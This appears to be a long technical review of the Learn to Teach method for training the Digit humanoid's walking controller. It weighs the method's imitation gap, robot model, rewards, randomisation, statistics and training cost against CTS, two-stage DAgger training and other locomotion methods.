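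A2D corrects for this by multiplying each update by the action's probability under the expert, divided by its probability under the mixture, so that actions the expert would hardly ever choose count for very little. Wu's team describes no such correction. Without one, the teacher is trained partly on mistakes it would not have made, because rare actions are weighted like typical ones. If such an action turns out badly, the update pushes the teacher's mean away from it, and the push is stronger the further the action was from the mean.

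Increasing the student's share slowly from zero should limit the damage, because the student has time to catch up with the teacher before its share becomes large.

### What mixing did on Digit

Wu and colleagues measured how much the student's actions differed from the teacher's under L2T, two-stage training and L2T without mixing. They report that L2T reduced the difference. This is the most direct evidence that mixing helps, but the effect looks small. The marks on the chart's axis run only from 5.1 to 5.9, which suggests a reduction of at most a seventh.

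A difference of more than 5 also raises doubts about whether the policies are close enough for the PPO argument to hold. The difference may include the randomness in both policies' actions, in which case their mean actions could be much closer than that. Wu's team doesn't report the spread of the actions, so it is hard to tell.

Their second piece of evidence is that the L2T student tilts its toe pad up slightly as it steps, as its teacher does, while the student trained with DAgger keeps the pad parallel to the ground. This shows that the L2T student copies its teacher more closely, but not that it walks better. The team's own argument about the stairs implies that a student without a map should sometimes move differently from its teacher. The two students also had almost the same success rate in simulation.

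The team then trained with final mixing coefficients of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Training became unstable when the coefficient was too large, which they attribute to too many samples from a poor student. That fits the problem with PPO, but confirming it would require testing a version with A2D's correction. The comparison of terrain progress doesn't include a run with a coefficient of zero, so it can help choose the amount of mixing but doesn't show that the robot walks better with mixing than without it.

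By contrast, DAgger and A2D often worked best when the student took over almost immediately. DAgger's expert is fixed, so a bad student can't make it worse, and A2D has its correction. Their test problems were also much simpler than controlling a humanoid with twenty motorised joints.

L2T also narrows the gap by giving the teacher the same noisy sensor readings as the student, in addition to its privileged information. This may make the teacher less likely to rely on very precise readings, but it still has the map of the ground.

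### Changing what the teacher learns

The other main approach is to train the teacher to behave in ways that the student can copy. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward at every step:

$$r(s,a) - \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_t(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_s(\cdot|o)\right)$$

In practice they also weight the penalty. The teacher now loses reward whenever it enters a situation where the student would act differently. Another term in its update pulls its actions directly towards the student's. On the stairs, strides of 40 and 20 centimetres would be penalised because the student can't reproduce them. Taking a 10-centimetre step every time would not be penalised once the student had learned to do it. If the penalty were large enough, the teacher would give up some speed and take the short step.

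They tested this on a simulated drone that had to fly between pillars. The teacher knew the distance to every pillar, while the student had a camera with a limited field of view. Ordinary teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time but often flew without pointing the camera at the obstacles. Students trained with DAgger succeeded 8% of the time. With the penalty and the pull, the teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, and the student's success rate rose to 46%.

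The same design reached 38% without the penalty and the pull, so most of that improvement had another cause, probably that the teacher and student shared the layer that produces the actions. The remaining 8 points could be chance, because they are an average over only three training runs and the results without alignment varied by 11 points. The change in the camera's direction is more convincing because it is exactly what the method should produce.

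In a second task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. It succeeded 47% of the time without the pull towards the student's actions, and 74% without the penalty. The paper reports a success rate of 77% for the full method in one part and 88% in another. The pull seems to matter more than the penalty.

Penalising the teacher can also make it worse at the task. When Mammadov and colleagues tried the method on a simulated running task, the teacher's score fell from 2,187 to 963, and the student reached 721. Their own method, RAIL, restricts the teacher's information without changing the reward. Two networks condense the teacher's and the student's observations into short lists of numbers. Training makes the two lists similar when they describe the same moment and different when they describe different moments. Information that only the teacher has can't help make the lists similar, so the teacher's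 list tends to leave it out. The teacher learns to act from its list alone, and the student uses the same policy with its own list.

On the running task, RAIL's teacher scored 2,628 and its student 2,510. In the task with the hidden corner, the student always succeeded. To check that the teacher had lost its private information, the researchers trained another network to guess the target corner from the teacher's list. It was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

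The method depends on keeping the reward from influencing the two condensing networks. When the researchers let the reward influence them, the teacher's list again contained private information, and the student's success rate in the corner task fell to 28%.

RAIL's results are much stronger than L2T's evidence on the gap, but they come from four simulated tasks, none of which was humanoid walking. Two were easy enough for a student to solve by reinforcement learning without a teacher. A walking teacher limited in this way would also lose some of the information about the ground that makes it quick to train, while L2T's teacher keeps all of it.

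## What does the robot sense, and what is it trained on?

Most of the inputs to L2T's student describe Digit's own body. Digit is unusually hard to simulate, so Wu's team had to put much of their effort into simulating the robot as well as into the algorithm.

### A leg full of rods

Digit is about 1.6 metres tall. *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier walking controller trained for Digit at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the robot's weight as 45 kilograms. *Humanoid SRL* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later Georgia Tech project that gave Digit a third arm, gives it as about 48 kilograms.

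Wu and colleagues count 30 degrees of freedom, or independent ways for the robot to move. Motors drive 20 of them, four in each arm and six in each leg, and the rest move passively. The manufacturer, Agility Robotics, gives 28 in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap With NVIDIA Isaac Lab*. The Berkeley team lists only 24 joints, so its count of 30 apparently includes six for the movement of the whole body.

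The shin and heel joints contain leaf springs. Two motors tilt each foot through pushrods, and another rod from the hip controls the heel. Each leg therefore has three closed loops, in which two parts are connected by more than one route.

Loops are a problem because most fast simulators treat a robot as a tree. They start at the torso and calculate the position of the thigh, then the shin, then the foot. A rod adds a second route to the same point, and the positions calculated along both routes must match at every time step. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025), for example, models a linkage in another humanoid's leg as two chains whose ends must coincide.

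The simulator has to find the forces that hold those ends together. *Kamino* (Tsounis, Maloisel and colleagues, 2026) explains that many simulators for graphics processors do this by repeated local corrections, which work poorly when they have to handle loops and ground contact at the same time. The joined ends can drift apart, rigid parts can behave as if soft, or the calculation can fail. A policy might then learn to rely on the simulated foot giving way slightly, which the real foot doesn't do.

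Isaac Gym, the predecessor of Isaac Lab, didn't support closed loops, so *Words into Action* (2023) replaced the rods in Digit's legs with virtual springs. The physics engine described in *Isaac Lab* (2025) does support them, but Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, found that some of its early Isaac Lab policies made the robot walk steadily in simulation but slide around wildly in reality. Its engineers spent six months tracing the problem to simplified collision shapes, inaccurately modeled energy losses in the motors and transmissions, and instabilities in the simulation of the closed loops.

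Wu's team built their own model of Digit for Isaac Lab. They call this "a significant portion of our work", although they don't claim it as an algorithmic advance. They don't report how closely the model's movements match the real robot's, so the main evidence for its accuracy is that the finished controller worked.

### What each network receives

The student receives 94 numbers at each time step and the teacher 617, according to the list in the accepted paper:

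| Input | Numbers | Student | Teacher |
|---|---:|:---:|:---:|
| Gait clock | 2 | yes | yes |
| Velocity of the body, with noise | 3 | yes | yes |
| Turning rate of the body, with noise | 3 | yes | yes |
| Direction of gravity (tilt), with noise | 3 | yes | yes |
| Commanded velocity | 3 | yes | yes |
| Joint positions, with noise | 30 | yes | yes |
| Joint speeds, with noise | 30 | yes | yes |
| Previous command | 20 | yes | yes |
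| Exact position, orientation and motion of the body | 20 | no | yes |
| Environment parameters | 316 | no | yes |
| Height of the ground at points around the robot | 187 | no | yes |

The clock, the commanded velocity and the previous command have no noise because the robot's software produces them and doesn't have to measure anything.

The 187 ground heights give the teacher a map of the terrain, which helps it walk down stairs. The points probably form a rectangular grid, since 187 is 11 times 17. The environment parameters describe the simulated physics. The teacher also receives the robot's exact position in the simulated world, which is a surprising input for walking. If the terrain stays in the same place throughout training, the teacher could learn where particular stairs are, which the student can't work out.

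The March 2025 preprint also lists exact joint positions and speeds among the teacher's inputs. The accepted paper leaves these out, so its teacher apparently has only the same noisy joint readings as the student.

### A velocity estimate from the manufacturer

Digit has sensors that measure its joint angles and tilt, but none that measures how fast its body is moving over the ground. Wu and colleagues take that velocity, one of the student's inputs, from Agility's own low-level software.

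The robot can't find its velocity just by adding up its measured accelerations, because small errors accumulate, as *ADAPT* (2026) points out. If the robot's estimate of its tilt is wrong by one degree, it counts a small part of gravity as a forward acceleration of 0.17 metres per second squared. After ten seconds, its velocity estimate is wrong by 1.7 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk.

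One common remedy is to assume that a planted foot doesn't move and calculate the body's motion from how the leg joints move, as *Leaning Over to Reach Far-Away Objects* (2026) does. But if the foot slides backwards at 0.1 metres per second, the estimate of the body's forward velocity will be 0.1 metres per second too high. *ADAPT* avoids that assumption by calculating the velocity from laser scanner measurements.

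Wu's team doesn't describe how Agility's software makes its estimate. They note that rain-soaked ground gives way underfoot and makes the robot's motion harder to estimate. Training with noise should help the student tolerate some error. However, the published noise formula describes random errors, which tend to average out over many steps, while a sliding foot can push the estimate in the same direction throughout the slide.

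L2T's controller replaces the manufacturer's walking controller but still relies on the manufacturer's software to estimate the body's velocity. A team with a different robot would need its own velocity estimate. The student in Liu and colleagues' later version also receives the body's velocity.

### From target to torque

The policy sets new joint targets fifty times a second. To reach them, a proportional-derivative (PD) controller calculates the torque, or turning force, a thousand times a second:

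$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\mathrm{target}} - q) + K_d\,(\dot{q}_{\mathrm{target}} - \dot{q})$$

Here $q$ is the joint's measured position and $\dot{q}$ its speed. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring. Wu's team sets the target speed to zero, so the second term acts as a brake. They tuned the gains $K_p$ and $K_d$ by experiment and don't give the values in the paper.

For a realistic $K_p$, NVIDIA's *Tutorial 13* uses 200 for the knee of another humanoid, the Unitree H1. Suppose that Digit's knee has the same gain and a $K_d$ of 5. The knee is at 0.30 radians and turning at 0.5 radians per second, and the policy sets a target of 0.40. The torque is

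$$200 \times (0.40 - 0.30) - 5 \times 0.5 = 17.5 \text{ newton metres}$$

Ten milliseconds later, the knee might be at 0.31 radians and turning at 1.5 radians per second. The target is still 0.40 radians, but the torque has fallen to 10.5 newton metres. The PD controller calculates the torque 20 times before the policy sets a new target.

A joint under load never reaches its target. If the knee needs 50 newton metres to hold the robot up, it has to stay 0.25 radians away from the target for the spring term to produce that torque, so the policy has to learn to aim past the position it needs. The joint also yields a little when something pushes on it, and how much it yields depends on gains that people chose by hand.

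### Twenty-one rewards

The reward at each time step is a weighted sum of 21 terms, many of which come from Isaac Lab's tasks for robots with two or four legs. The terms include the usual ones for commanded speed, falls and sliding feet, as well as penalties for leaning, large torques, and holding the hips and arms far from their normal positions.

Two labels in the published list look wrong. They describe penalties for horizontal speed and turning, which would work against the rewards for following commands. Designers normally penalise bouncing and rocking instead, so the team probably swapped the axes when writing the list.

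Wu and colleagues designed some of the terms specifically for Digit, and they single out two of these. One rewards a foot for following a planned height as it swings forward:

$$r = \exp\left(-\left\|h_{\mathrm{foot}} - h_{\mathrm{target}}\right\|\right)$$

The planned path is a fifth-degree polynomial. Its six coefficients are enough to set the foot's height, speed and acceleration both when it leaves the ground and when it lands.

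Wu's team measures the foot's height relative to the robot's centre of mass, because a fixed target above the starting floor makes no sense once the robot has climbed a hill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Digit's centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor and the foot should rise 15 centimetres. At the top of its swing, the foot should be 75 centimetres below the centre of mass, wherever the robot is. A foot that rises 15 centimetres also clears a 10-centimetre stair, even if the policy has no information about the stair.

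The reward also includes a foot clearance term, which measures the foot's height above the floor. Wu and colleagues found that this term and the body-relative reward produce very different movements. They report that they could not train a policy that was robust on uneven ground without the body-relative reward. In the March preprint they said it seemed to be the most important term, but in the accepted paper they call it one of the most important. They published no training curves for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

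The effect is somewhat surprising given the printed formula. If the formula uses metres, the robot still receives $e^{-0.15}$, or 86% of the full reward, when a foot that should be 15 centimetres up stays on the ground. Either the code scales the error differently, or a small difference in reward, repeated at every step, is enough to produce the effect.

The body-relative height may also narrow the imitation gap. The student can calculate its foot's position relative to its body from its joint angles, but it can't measure the height of the ground. A teacher rewarded for a body-relative movement needs its map less, so its movements should be easier to copy. Wu's team doesn't make this argument or test it.

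The other reward designed for Digit sets the rhythm. It compares the force under the foot with a clock signal:

$$\phi(t) = \sin\left(\frac{2\pi t}{0.68}\right)$$

The signal is positive for the first 0.34 seconds of each cycle, when the foot should be on the ground, and negative for the next 0.34 seconds, when the foot should be in the air. The other foot presumably follows the same clock half a cycle later.

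Each half of the cycle lasts 17 time steps. The robot earns a constant $c_1$ at every step when the foot matches the clock and loses $c_2$ when it doesn't. If both constants are 1, the robot earns 34 points per cycle for a perfectly timed foot. If the foot lands 0.06 seconds late, it is wrong for three steps, and the robot scores 31 − 3 = 28.

This term has the largest positive weight in the list, four times the weight on following the commanded walking speed. Training therefore strongly rewards Digit for keeping the same rhythm on every surface, so it has to change speed mainly by changing the length of its steps. At half a metre per second, each step is 17 centimetres long.

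Agility Robotics is sceptical of long lists of rewards. In its article, the company compares rewards that suppress bad behaviour to duct tape, because they pile up and hide the real cause of the behaviour. After correcting its simulator, the company needed only a handful of rewards, for qualities such as low energy use and symmetry. Wu's team rebuilt the robot model but also kept 21 reward terms, so it is hard to tell whether some of them make up for remaining errors in the model.

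### Random physics and harder ground

The accepted paper lists seven kinds of randomisation: friction, gravity, the robot's starting location, its joints, mass added to its body, outside forces and pushes. Wu's team reports that varying friction and adding pushes greatly improved robustness.

Yet the same paper states that the walking experiments "randomize only the base mass", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement. The sentence may refer only to the environment parameters that the teacher receives, but friction ought to be one of those. If only mass varied, most of the 316 parameters would be the same for every simulated robot and carry no useful information. Whether friction varied matters for slippery ground, because training with a single friction value does little to prepare a policy for less grip.

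The paper gives no ranges either. Liu and colleagues do for their later work, in which they scaled friction down by as much as half and varied mass and gravity by 10%. They also varied motor strength and delayed commands by up to 20 milliseconds, neither of which Wu lists. But they trained Digit for different tasks in a different simulator, so their settings are only a rough guide.

For terrain, Wu's team used a ready-made map from Isaac Lab with flat ground, slopes, stepping stones and pyramid-shaped stairs going up and down. Every terrain except flat ground has a difficulty between 0 and 1, which for slopes means an angle between 0 and 40 degrees. A robot can stand still on a 40-degree slope only if the friction coefficient is at least 0.84. The Berkeley team's simulated slopes went up to a 10% grade, or about 6 degrees.

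Robots that follow their velocity commands well move on to harder ground, and those that fail move back to easier ground. This arrangement, called a curriculum, keeps robots from repeatedly falling on difficult terrain, such as steep stairs, early in training.

The paper is also inconsistent about the number of terrains. It says the map has seven, but averages the difficulty over "the 6 terrain setups". The team may have left flat ground out of the average because it has no difficulty setting. Even so, they name only five terrains, or six if upward and downward slopes count separately.

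### How much credit belongs to joint training?

Joint training made the controller more efficient to train, but most of its walking ability probably comes from what L2T shares with the two-stage method. In simulation, L2T's student succeeded in 96% of trials, and a two-stage student with the same network design and settings succeeded in 94%. Georgia Tech (2026) attributed the controller's success to the new training method. That goes further than the paper, in which Wu's team doesn't claim that L2T produces a better final policy.

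The Berkeley controller also shows that Digit could walk reliably outdoors without L2T. Radosavovic and colleagues trained a teacher first and a student second, and they developed a way to simulate Digit's closed loops. They tested the robot outdoors all day for a week, on surfaces including concrete, rubber and grass, and saw no falls, though they didn't report crossing sand. In Agility's simulator, their controller outperformed the company's own on steps and unstable planks.

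A good simulated environment isn't enough by itself, though. None of the other single-stage methods that Wu's team tried on the task succeeded in more than 74% of trials. In the third-arm project, Liu and colleagues compared L2T with a version of PPO that trains only one policy. L2T's student earned 96% of its teacher's reward on average, compared with 92% for the PPO policy. This suggests that L2T helps modestly, but they trained each policy only once per task.

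Wu's team doesn't report testing the two-stage student outdoors on the real robot, which is the most useful missing test. If that student could cross the same sand and gravel, the success would be due to the rewards, the robot model and the randomisation rather than to training the teacher and student together.

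## How much training does the method save, and compared with what?

L2T trains Digit's controller on about 500 million samples, half of what the two-stage method used. For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a two-stage teacher on 500 million samples and then its student on another 500 million. With L2T, the teacher and student shared one set of 500 million, and the student ended up about as good as the two-stage student. Wu's team puts the saving at roughly 12 hours on a graphics processor.

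At fifty time steps a second, 500 million samples amount to 116 days of continuous walking, or about 41 minutes for each of 4,096 simulated robots.

Saving twelve hours, the length of one overnight run, matters mainly because engineers train a controller repeatedly. They try it on the robot, find something that the simulator got wrong, correct it and train again. A team that trains ten times would save five days.

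### Does half the data mean half the time?

L2T halves the simulation, but it still has to update both networks, just as the two-stage method does. Suppose that simulating one sample takes a time $c_{\mathrm{sim}}$, and that learning from it takes $c_t$ for the teacher and $c_s$ for the student. The two-stage method spends $c_{\mathrm{sim}}$ twice and L2T spends it once, so

$$\text{share of time saved} = \frac{c_{\mathrm{sim}}}{2c_{\mathrm{sim}} + c_t + c_s}$$

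L2T saves half the training time if the updates take almost no time, and a third if simulating a sample takes as long as the two updates together.

Wu and colleagues write that they save "equivalently 50% training time", which may mean they calculated the hours from the number of samples. If so, the real saving is somewhat smaller than 12 hours.

The updates probably took a noticeable share of the time. If 12 hours is half of the two-stage total, L2T's run also took about 12 hours, or 11,600 samples a second. Wang and colleagues, who developed the single-stage method CTS, trained a four-legged robot on about 590 million samples in 105 minutes, or 94,000 samples a second, on one RTX 4090 graphics card. Digit's closed loops and larger number of motors must explain part of that eightfold difference, and Wu's team doesn't name its graphics processor. But Wang's team also made only 20 policy adjustments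 for every 197,000 samples, while the settings in Wu's March 2025 preprint imply 960 for every 49,000, if the batches consist of single records. That is almost 200 times as many adjustments per sample, so larger batches might have saved Wu's team as much time as joint training did.

The saving also depends on how long the two-stage student trains. Wang's team also ran a two-stage comparison, training the teacher for 3,000 rounds and the student for 2,000. If joint training had matched that student within the teacher's 3,000 rounds, it would have saved 40% of the samples. Wu's team gave the student as many samples as the teacher and doesn't report how well a student would have done with fewer.

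### The rivals

Wu and colleagues also compared L2T with three other single-stage training methods. All three use an asymmetric critic, as Pinto's team did with their robot arm.

CTS divides the simulated robots into two groups. In Wang's version, 6,144 robots belong to the teacher group and 2,048 to the student group. For the teacher's robots, an encoder network condenses the privileged information into a list of 32 numbers. For the student's robots, another encoder produces such a list from the last few time steps of ordinary readings. A single policy network then turns either list, together with the current readings, into an action. PPO trains this policy on the samples from both groups, while the student's encoder learns only by matching the teacher's:

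$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} = \left\|E_s(o_{t-H:t}) - E_t(s_t)\right\|^2$$

$E_s$ and $E_t$ are the two encoders, and $H$ is the history length, which Wang's team set to five. The CTS student therefore copies a description of the situation instead of an action. Its description will be imperfect, but the policy learns from the reward how to act on it.

Regularised online adaptation (ROA), designed for a legged robot with an arm, also has two encoders and one policy. In some rounds, the policy uses the privileged encoder and learns from the reward. In others, it uses the student's encoder, and only that encoder learns. Wang and colleagues object that the policy never learns by trial and error from the output of the student's encoder, which is the only one it will have on a real robot.

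Denoising world model learning (DWL) has no teacher. According to Wu's team, its encoder learns to reconstruct the privileged state from the robot's own noisy sensor readings while the policy learns to walk.

Wu's team tested one student from each method in 4,096 simulated environments, with randomly chosen speed commands:

| Method | Training | Student's success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| L2T | one stage, separate teacher and student networks | 96% |
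| Two-stage, with DAgger | teacher first, then student | 94% |
| CTS | one stage, shared policy network | 74% |
| ROA | one stage, shared policy network | 73% |
| DWL | one stage, no teacher | 27% |

Wu's team also trained a recurrent network directly with PPO and published its training curve, but no success rate. The test used the training environments, so it measured how well the students had learned familiar terrain. The team doesn't define success.

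The 27% figure for DWL is too unreliable to use because it measures Wu and colleagues' own reconstruction of the method. They write that they couldn't get competitive results from DWL because its published description lacked details, though they doubt that it could do much better than ROA, since the two methods are similar.

Learn to Teach attributes the gap between its method and CTS and ROA to their lack of a separate teacher policy. It argues that the student has to find the rewarding movements by itself while its encoder is still poor. That describes DWL and plain PPO well, but not CTS. In Wang's CTS, three-quarters of the robots had the privileged information and trained the same policy network, so they could find those movements for the student. In ROA, too, the policy learns from the reward while using the privileged encoder.

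Wu et al.'s other explanation is more convincing. They measured a large gap between the CTS teacher and student, and point out that the two learn from separate samples and are connected only by matching their encoders. In L2T, the student picks some of the teacher's actions, so the teacher has to deal with the consequences of the student's mistakes, but the CTS teacher never does.

The students' memories may also have differed. L2T's student and the two-stage student had the same recurrent network, while Wang's original CTS student had a memory of only five time steps, or a tenth of a second. A short memory could hurt Digit's performance on stairs, as it did for Lee's four-legged robot on steps. Wu's team doesn't say what memory or settings they gave CTS, so part of the 22-point gap could come from these rather than from the method.

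### Is 96% better than 94%?

In their introduction, Wu and colleagues write that L2T performs better than two-stage training, but when they discuss the results, they write that they do not claim a better final policy. The success rates support only the second, more modest statement.

The 4,096 trials do rule out one kind of luck. A success rate $p$ measured over $n$ independent trials has a standard error of

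$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 0.31 percentage points for L2T and 0.37 for the two-stage student. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.31^2 + 0.37^2}$, or 0.48 points. The measured difference of 2 points is about four times as large. In numbers of robots, about 164 failed under L2T and 246 under two-stage training, and a different draw of terrain and commands would hardly ever reverse that. (The published rates are rounded, so the exact difference could be anywhere between 1 and 3 points.)

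But this calculation leaves out the randomness in training, where the networks start from random weights, the policies try random actions, and the simulator applies random pushes. If Wu's team trained L2T again, they would get a different network with a different success rate. All 4,096 trials of a method tested the same network, so they don't show how much that rate would vary between training runs. Wu and colleagues don't report how many times they trained each method.

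Results from another walking robot give an idea of how large this effect is. In *LIPM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Perceptive Locomotion in Bipedal Robots*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained each version of their controller three times from different random starts and tested it in 1,024 environments. On stairs, their best version succeeded 80.3% of the time, with a spread of 4.4 points. At that success rate, 1,024 trials have a standard error of 1.2 points, so most of the spread must come from differences between training runs. Across all their terrains and versions, the spread ranged from 0.6 to 6.2 points.

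Su's team tested on very hard terrain, and success rates close to 100% usually vary less between runs. But even if the standard deviation were only 1.5 points, single runs would often differ by 2 points. Wu's team would then need about five runs of each method for a 2-point difference to be twice its standard error.

L2T could also be a point or two worse on average than two-stage training, and one run of each might not reveal it. For most users, halving the number of samples would still be worth that loss. The 22-point lead over CTS is too large to come from chance variation between runs, so it probably reflects a real difference between L2T and the version of CTS that Wu's team trained.

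### CTS with other teams

Wang and colleagues had got much better results from CTS. They compared CTS, ROA and two-stage training on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, with the same settings, networks of the same size and five random starts for each method. The CTS student followed speed commands with 18% less error than the two-stage student on smooth slopes, 19% less on rough slopes, 22% less among scattered obstacles and 8% less on stairs. The team then shoved the robots hard enough to change their speed by 2.5 metres per second. CTS students stayed up about five percentage points more often than two-stage students, which had the lowest survival rate of any method tested. The team suggests that two-stage students fell more often because they learned only to imitate, so their training never rewarded them for keeping their balance.

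The two comparisons measure different things. Wang's team gave every method 5,000 rounds in total, about 980 million samples, and looked for the best student. Wu's team looked for how much training L2T needs to match a two-stage student. They didn't report how L2T performs with a full billion samples, which would show whether using the saved training can also produce a better controller.

Wang's results also count against one of Wu's objections to CTS, that sharing a policy disrupts training. The CTS teacher did almost as well as a policy that trained alone and always had the privileged information.

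But four-legged robots are much harder to knock over than two-legged ones, and the evidence from a humanoid favours Wu. *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (2025) describes a test on Oli, LimX Dynamics's humanoid, which is 1.65 metres tall and has 31 motorised joints. The LimX researchers trained every method with the same network and settings for 8,000 rounds. CTS learned more slowly than their own method and levelled off on easier terrain. Its success rate also dropped clearly on high stairs and at higher speeds. One of the researchers, Hua Chen, had helped develop CTS, so the team is unlikely to have set it up badly.

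The LimX researchers' own method, successive teacher–student training, keeps the shared policy network and two encoders of CTS and mainly changes the timing. For the first 4,000 rounds, the teacher controls all 4,096 robots, and the student's encoder only learns to match the teacher's. The student's share of the robots then rises gradually to half. The researchers think that starting both together, as CTS does, gives the shared network conflicting gradients early on. An adjustment that helps the teacher's robots may hurt the student's, because the student's encoder still produces almost meaningless descriptions of the ground.

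This suggests another explanation for L2T's lead over CTS. Wu's team credits the separate networks and mixed samples, but L2T also starts with the student's share at zero, and on Oli a late start was enough to improve on CTS without separate networks. Comparing L2T directly with the successive scheme would help separate the two explanations, but neither team has reported such a comparison.

In the more recent *JEPLO*, Yuan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also delay the student. They trained a four-legged robot to climb stairs and boxes up to 53 centimetres high using a laser scanner. Their controller builds on CTS, but to keep learning stable, they let the teacher control all the robots for the first 5,000 of 15,000 rounds, then raised the student's share to a quarter over the next 5,000.

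Several groups have used CTS successfully on real robots, but most didn't test whether it was better than training in stages. Yuan's team used it in all five controllers they compared, because they were studying ways of representing the laser scans. Su's team extended it to use camera input on a two-legged robot with point feet, which walked outdoors over grass, gravel and stairs. Their experiments varied the rewards and the critics, but not the training scheme.

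Affonso, Angarola and colleagues came closest to such a test in *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026). They adapted CTS to a four-legged robot with a depth camera, using a policy that blends the outputs of several "expert" networks according to the terrain ahead. They compared this with specialists trained separately for each terrain. One version switched between the specialists, and another used DAgger to merge them into a single student. On a simulated course that joined all the terrains, the jointly trained policy finished 14 of 15 attempts, the switching version 11 and the merged version 8. With only 15 attempts each, a gap like the one between 14 and 11 would arise by chance about one time in three, and one like that between 14 and 8 about one time in thirty.

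The same policies differed more on scattered blocks, which none of them had trained on. The jointly trained policy succeeded in 73% of 45 attempts and the merged one in 11%. However, Affonso's team trained the teacher with the student and the experts with one another for the joint policy, but trained them all separately for the merged one. Their results don't show which of these two differences helped.

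There is good reason to expect some benefit from training the teacher and student together. In two-stage training, a shared policy learns only from the teacher's accurate description of the ground, so it is never trained to handle the student's errors. This argument applies less directly to L2T, whose student has its own policy network.

### Teams that still train in stages

Training in separate stages is still common, and some of the best recent walking controllers were trained this way. *SOLO* (2026) first trained a teacher, then a student that still received the true shape of the ground, and finally had the student work from a map that another network reconstructed from a depth camera. The humanoid then completed 69 of 70 trials on seven kinds of obstacle, failing once on stepping stones, and walked a 1.5-kilometre outdoor route without a fall or a reset.

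In the middle stage, they compared three ways of training the student. With reinforcement learning alone, it reached an average terrain level just under 5. Adding the usual imitation loss raised this to about 5.1. Their own method reached about 5.5, the highest average that the set-up allowed. It also subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

$$r_t - \beta\left\|\mu_s(o_{t+1}) - \mu_t(s_{t+1})\right\|^2$$

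Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the average actions of the student and the teacher, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The student loses reward when its action leads to a situation where it will disagree with the teacher, so it learns to stay in situations where it can follow the teacher. L2T's imitation loss has no such term, although Wu's team could add one. The comparison covers only methods that train in stages, so it isn't evidence for or against joint training.

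*HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also trains the teacher and student in separate stages. It aims to make humanoids such as Boston Dynamics' Atlas walk the way people do. The teacher learns to reproduce a person's movement from a full recording. The student then learns to copy the teacher using only its own sensor readings and a speed command. A further stage of reinforcement learning teaches the student to follow commands that the recordings don't cover.

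Zhang's team did test a single-stage alternative, which had no teacher. On walking forwards, walking backwards and turning, its errors were 16% higher for speed, 55% higher for turning rate and 71% higher for joint positions. When it had to sidestep, the robot took a few steps and then stood almost still. Like Lee's test on a four-legged robot, this result supports having a teacher, but it doesn't show that the teacher has to finish training first.

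Cameras may be one practical reason to train the teacher and student in separate stages. L2T needs both the teacher's and the student's observations for every sample. Computing both takes almost no extra time for Digit, but camera images take far longer to compute. With separate stages, the teacher can be trained without images, and only the student needs them. CTS falls in between, because only the student's robots need images, and those were 15% of the total in the work by Affonso's team. L2T's advantage could therefore shrink or disappear on a robot that uses cameras to walk.

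### Walking in fifteen minutes

Other researchers have cut training time much further by changing the learning algorithm. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking controllers for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090 GPU. The simulated robots walked on a mix of flat and rough ground. The team varied the robots' mass, friction and motor response, delayed their commands and pushed them every few seconds, then ran the controllers on the real robots.

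Most of the speed comes from using each sample many times. Seo's team replaced PPO with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose, so old samples remain useful. One of these, FastSAC, is a version of Soft Actor-Critic, which Wu's team had used in their 2024 preprint. Seo's team ran FastSAC with thousands of simulated robots and batches of up to about 8,000 samples. They also updated the networks more times per simulation step, which usually shortened training. PPO took clearly longer to learn the same tasks, and it struggled when the pushes came every one to three seconds.

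They needed fewer than ten reward terms, compared with 21 for Digit. Having fewer terms means less tuning, and a short run makes it practical to try many settings.

The published training times cover a very wide range:

| Method | Robot | Camera or laser scanner | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|:---:|---|---:|
| Seo and colleagues | Unitree G1, Booster T1 (humanoids) | no | one RTX 4090 | 15 minutes |
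| CTS, by Wang and colleagues | Unitree A1 (four legs) | no | one RTX 4090 | 105 minutes |
| L2T, by Wu and colleagues | Digit (humanoid) | no | not stated | about 12 hours |
| CTS with a camera, by Su and colleagues | LimX TRON1 (two legs) | yes | one RTX 4090 | 12 hours |
| CTS with a laser scanner, by Yuan and colleagues | Unitree Go2 (four legs) | yes | one RTX 6000 Pro | 12 hours |
| CTS with expert networks, by Affonso and colleagues | Unitree Go1 (four legs) | yes | four A40s | 72 hours |

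These times aren't a fair way to rank the methods, because the robots and tasks are so different. Digit trained on stairs, stepping stones and steep slopes, and its closed loops are unusually slow to simulate. Seo's team lists only flat and rough ground for walking. Still, saving 12 hours is less impressive when another team can train a humanoid from scratch in 15 minutes.

For a robot that only has to cross moderately rough ground, the fast method is a direct alternative to L2T. Seo's team trained the walking policy in one run, without a teacher for it to copy. If that works, L2T has no second training stage to eliminate.

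A teacher is more likely to be worth having on stairs. A policy that Wang's team trained with PPO and no teacher followed speed commands relatively poorly on stairs, where the shape of the ground matters most. The LimX researchers found that PPO alone stopped progressing at easier terrain than either of their teacher–student methods did. But both teams used PPO, so an off-policy algorithm might still be able to learn such terrain without a teacher.

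The two approaches could also be combined, because L2T uses each sample to train two networks, while the off-policy algorithms use each sample many times to train one. Wu and colleagues state that any method of improving the teacher fits into L2T, so FastSAC could replace their PPO-style update.

FastSAC also doesn't assume, as PPO does, that the teacher chose every action it learns from. So Wu's team could let the student act more often with less risk of destabilizing the teacher's training.

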